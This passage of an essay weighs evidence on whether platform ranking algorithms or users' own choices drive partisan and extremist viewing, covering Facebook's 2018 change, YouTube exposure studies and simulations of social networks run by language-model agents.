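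Facebook defended the change and attributed partisan divisions to history, according to Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*. Those divisions certainly predate 2018. The documents are good evidence that Facebook's staff believed the ranking was making things worse, and that publishers said they were responding to it. They are weaker evidence of how much anger there would have been on Facebook without the change, because it reached everyone at about the same time and left no unaffected group for comparison. The survey comparison by Germano and colleagues, which was also not randomised, points in the same direction as the memos.

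Later experiments that gave some users a chronological feed don't settle the matter, because they measure the effect of sorting posts differently but not the effect of ranking on which posts people write. A party that has rewritten its posts for Facebook's ranking publishes the same posts to everybody, so a person with a chronological feed still sees them.

### Who watches extreme content?

Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) make the strongest case for blaming users more and algorithms less. In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, they review research on false and extremist content and conclude that most people see little of it, and that those who see a lot usually want it.

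Raw totals can make exposure to harmful content look more common than it is. Before the 2016 US election, posts by Russian trolls reached as many as 126 million Americans on Facebook, but they made up only 0.004% of what Americans saw in their News Feeds. Exposure is also concentrated among a small minority of users. About 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposures to links from dubious websites around that election, and 6.3% of YouTube users accounted for almost 80% of exposure to extremist channels in the second half of 2020.

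Budak and colleagues cite several studies of how viewers reached far-right and extremist videos on YouTube. Many viewers subscribed to the channels or followed links from fringe sites such as 4chan. In one dataset, 41% of views of far-right videos followed a link from outside YouTube, and 36% came directly after another YouTube video. Only 0.4% of YouTube's algorithmic recommendations led to videos from extremist channels. People who watched these channels were also more likely to have expressed hostile sexism and racial resentment beforehand, which suggests the videos did not create those attitudes from nothing.

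Such records show how someone arrived at a video, but not why they wanted it. In another study cited by Budak and colleagues, researchers came closer to separating the viewer's influence from the recommender's. They gave bots the viewing histories of real people and had them follow YouTube's recommendations. The bots watched less partisan content than the people did, which suggests that people's own choices made their viewing more partisan than the recommendations would have.

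People can also keep seeking out fringe content after a platform that supplied it closes. The far-right network Parler went offline after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, but its closure had no discernible effect on how much fringe content people consumed overall, because they moved to similar sites. A platform that stops recommending such content may therefore do little to change what its most determined viewers watch, though it can still avoid introducing new viewers to it.

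Most of this evidence dates from 2016 to 2020 and comes from the United States and Western Europe. Budak and colleagues expect more exposure elsewhere, because platforms spend less on moderation there. They also note the problems may have been worse before YouTube changed its system in 2019. The studies mostly describe services where people could subscribe to channels or arrive through a link. The Chinese app in the sleep experiment opens with a video already playing and its recommender picks the next one, so a viewer can express demand without looking for anything.

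In newer YouTube experiments by Liu and colleagues, slanted recommendations barely moved opinions, which supports part of the argument. But a platform remains responsible for its heaviest viewers even when average exposure is low. Budak and colleagues want platforms to measure exposure in this group specifically, because its members pose the greatest risk of violence or other serious harm.

### A network of language models

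In a simulation, researchers can change the ranking for everyone and start again from nothing, which no platform will allow. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built a small social network of 500 simulated users, each run by the language model GPT-4o-mini. They took the users' age, politics, religion and other traits from a survey of American voters, and had a language model add occupations and hobbies.

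At each of 10,000 steps, one user could write a post about a news story, repost something or follow somebody. Three familiar problems appeared:

- Users mostly followed their own side. On an index where −1 means that every link stays within a party and 1 means that every link crosses between parties, the network averaged −0.84, so about 92% of links stayed within a party.
- A few users got most of the attention. The top 10% had 75–80% of all followers, and 10% of posts received 90% of the reposts.
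- More partisan users had slightly more followers and reposts, though the correlations were only about 0.1.

Larooij and Törnberg overstate their result when they conclude that these problems can arise without recommendation algorithms or optimisation for engagement. Each user saw ten posts at a time, and five of them were popular posts from people the user did not follow. Picking posts by popularity is a simple form of engagement ranking.

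To test the effect of ranking by popularity, the researchers replaced the popular posts with recent ones. The largest following fell from about 203 people to 56. The Gini coefficient for followers, which is 0 if everyone has the same number and close to 1 if one user has nearly all of them, fell from 0.83 to 0.51. Ranking by popularity therefore caused much of the unequal attention. The political separation was no weaker with recent posts, so the ranking did not cause it, and the link between partisanship and influence became stronger.

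Other changes had mixed results. Favouring posts that showed empathy or reasoning moved the political index from −0.84 to −0.74 and weakened the advantage of partisan users, but it also concentrated attention slightly more. Showing more posts from the other side had little effect, because users still engaged mainly with their own. Larooij and Törnberg made these changes more extreme than a real platform would, and regard the results as upper limits on what such changes could achieve.

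### Are the simulated users anything like people?

The finding about political separation depends on the language model choosing whom to follow as a person would, and there is good evidence that such models exaggerate how much politics affects that choice. In *LLMs Generate Structurally Realistic Social Networks But Overestimate Political Homophily*, Chang, Chaszczewicz and colleagues (2024) asked six models to play people choosing friends. ("Homophily" is the tendency to form ties with similar people.) With the more realistic of their two best methods, friendships between parties were 66% rarer than expected by chance, compared with 47% rarer on the real Twitter. With GPT-4o, a larger relative of Larooij and Törnberg's model, no friendships crossed party lines.

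Adding hobbies did not help, because the model gave Democrats an interest in social justice and Republicans an interest in church activities. Larooij and Törnberg's simulated users also had hobbies written by a language model. Their network may have split by party largely because the model treats party as the main thing about a person. They repeated the simulation with two other language models, but that does not remove a bias that language models share.

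Researchers also can't correct for this by assuming that the models make everyone too extreme. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with 391 people in Britain who read online comments about subjects such as weight-loss drugs. The models gave too many neutral answers, and their simulated views changed more often than people's did but by smaller amounts. Five of the six models showed no consistent bias in one direction when given each person's starting beliefs, but the simulations failed when the models had to infer those beliefs from demographic and personality data.

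Simulated people are also too alike. *LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (2026) reports that their responses vary 20 to 300 times less than humans' responses. Budak and colleagues found that a small and unusual minority does most of the harmful viewing, and simulations with so little variation may leave such people out.

Larooij and Törnberg chose to reproduce broad patterns and accept less realistic individuals. But *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) found that language models can match how much a human group cooperates without matching how its members decide. A simulated network can therefore reproduce the broad patterns of a real one even though its users decide differently, and then respond wrongly when someone changes the ranking.

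The approach has had some success at predicting what a change to a feed will do. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (Li, Wertz and colleagues, 2026) ran 13,835 simulated users on feeds of 40 real posts. Adding two reliable news posts at random places in the feed raised news from 1.1% to 7.6% of users' actions. The effect's direction, and its size relative to the amount of news added, resembled those in an experiment with people. Moving the two posts near the top raised the figure to 40.8%, but Li and colleagues had no human result to compare with that. They recommend using such simulations to choose which ideas to test on people, which seems about right, but the simulations are weak evidence about why real users separate by party.

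### Choices with a history

Even the bot study, which comes closest to isolating users' choices, doesn't capture the effect of earlier recommendations. Suppose 10% of a viewer's videos would have been partisan if YouTube had never recommended anything, but after two years of recommendations the figure is 25%. From then on, 30% of the videos the viewer watches are partisan, compared with 20% for a bot that has the same history but follows the recommendations. The comparison correctly shows that current recommendations are more moderate than the viewer's choices, but it misses the 15 points that earlier recommendations added, because the bot starts with the same history.

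Users' subscriptions may also result from earlier recommendations. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, X's algorithm led people to follow more conservative activists. A researcher who studied those people later would count the activists' posts in their feeds as their own choice. Some of YouTube's subscribers to extremist channels may have found them through a recommendation years earlier, while others arrived from 4chan with their views already formed. Budak and colleagues accept that such feedback makes it hard to separate the effects of user demand from those of algorithms.

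Past recommendations can also cause a lack of demand. If Luo and colleagues are right, some users had shown little interest in celebrity videos because the recommender had seldom offered them any. The same could be true of local news or piano lessons, and a platform that took low engagement to mean lack of interest would keep withholding them.

A better experiment would randomly assign new users to different rankings from the day they join a platform. Researchers would record whom they followed and what they searched for over a year, then switch everyone to the same ranking and see which differences remained. New users would still bring tastes from other platforms, and publishers would still write for the ranking most people have. But the experiment would show how many of the choices that now look like demand began as recommendations.
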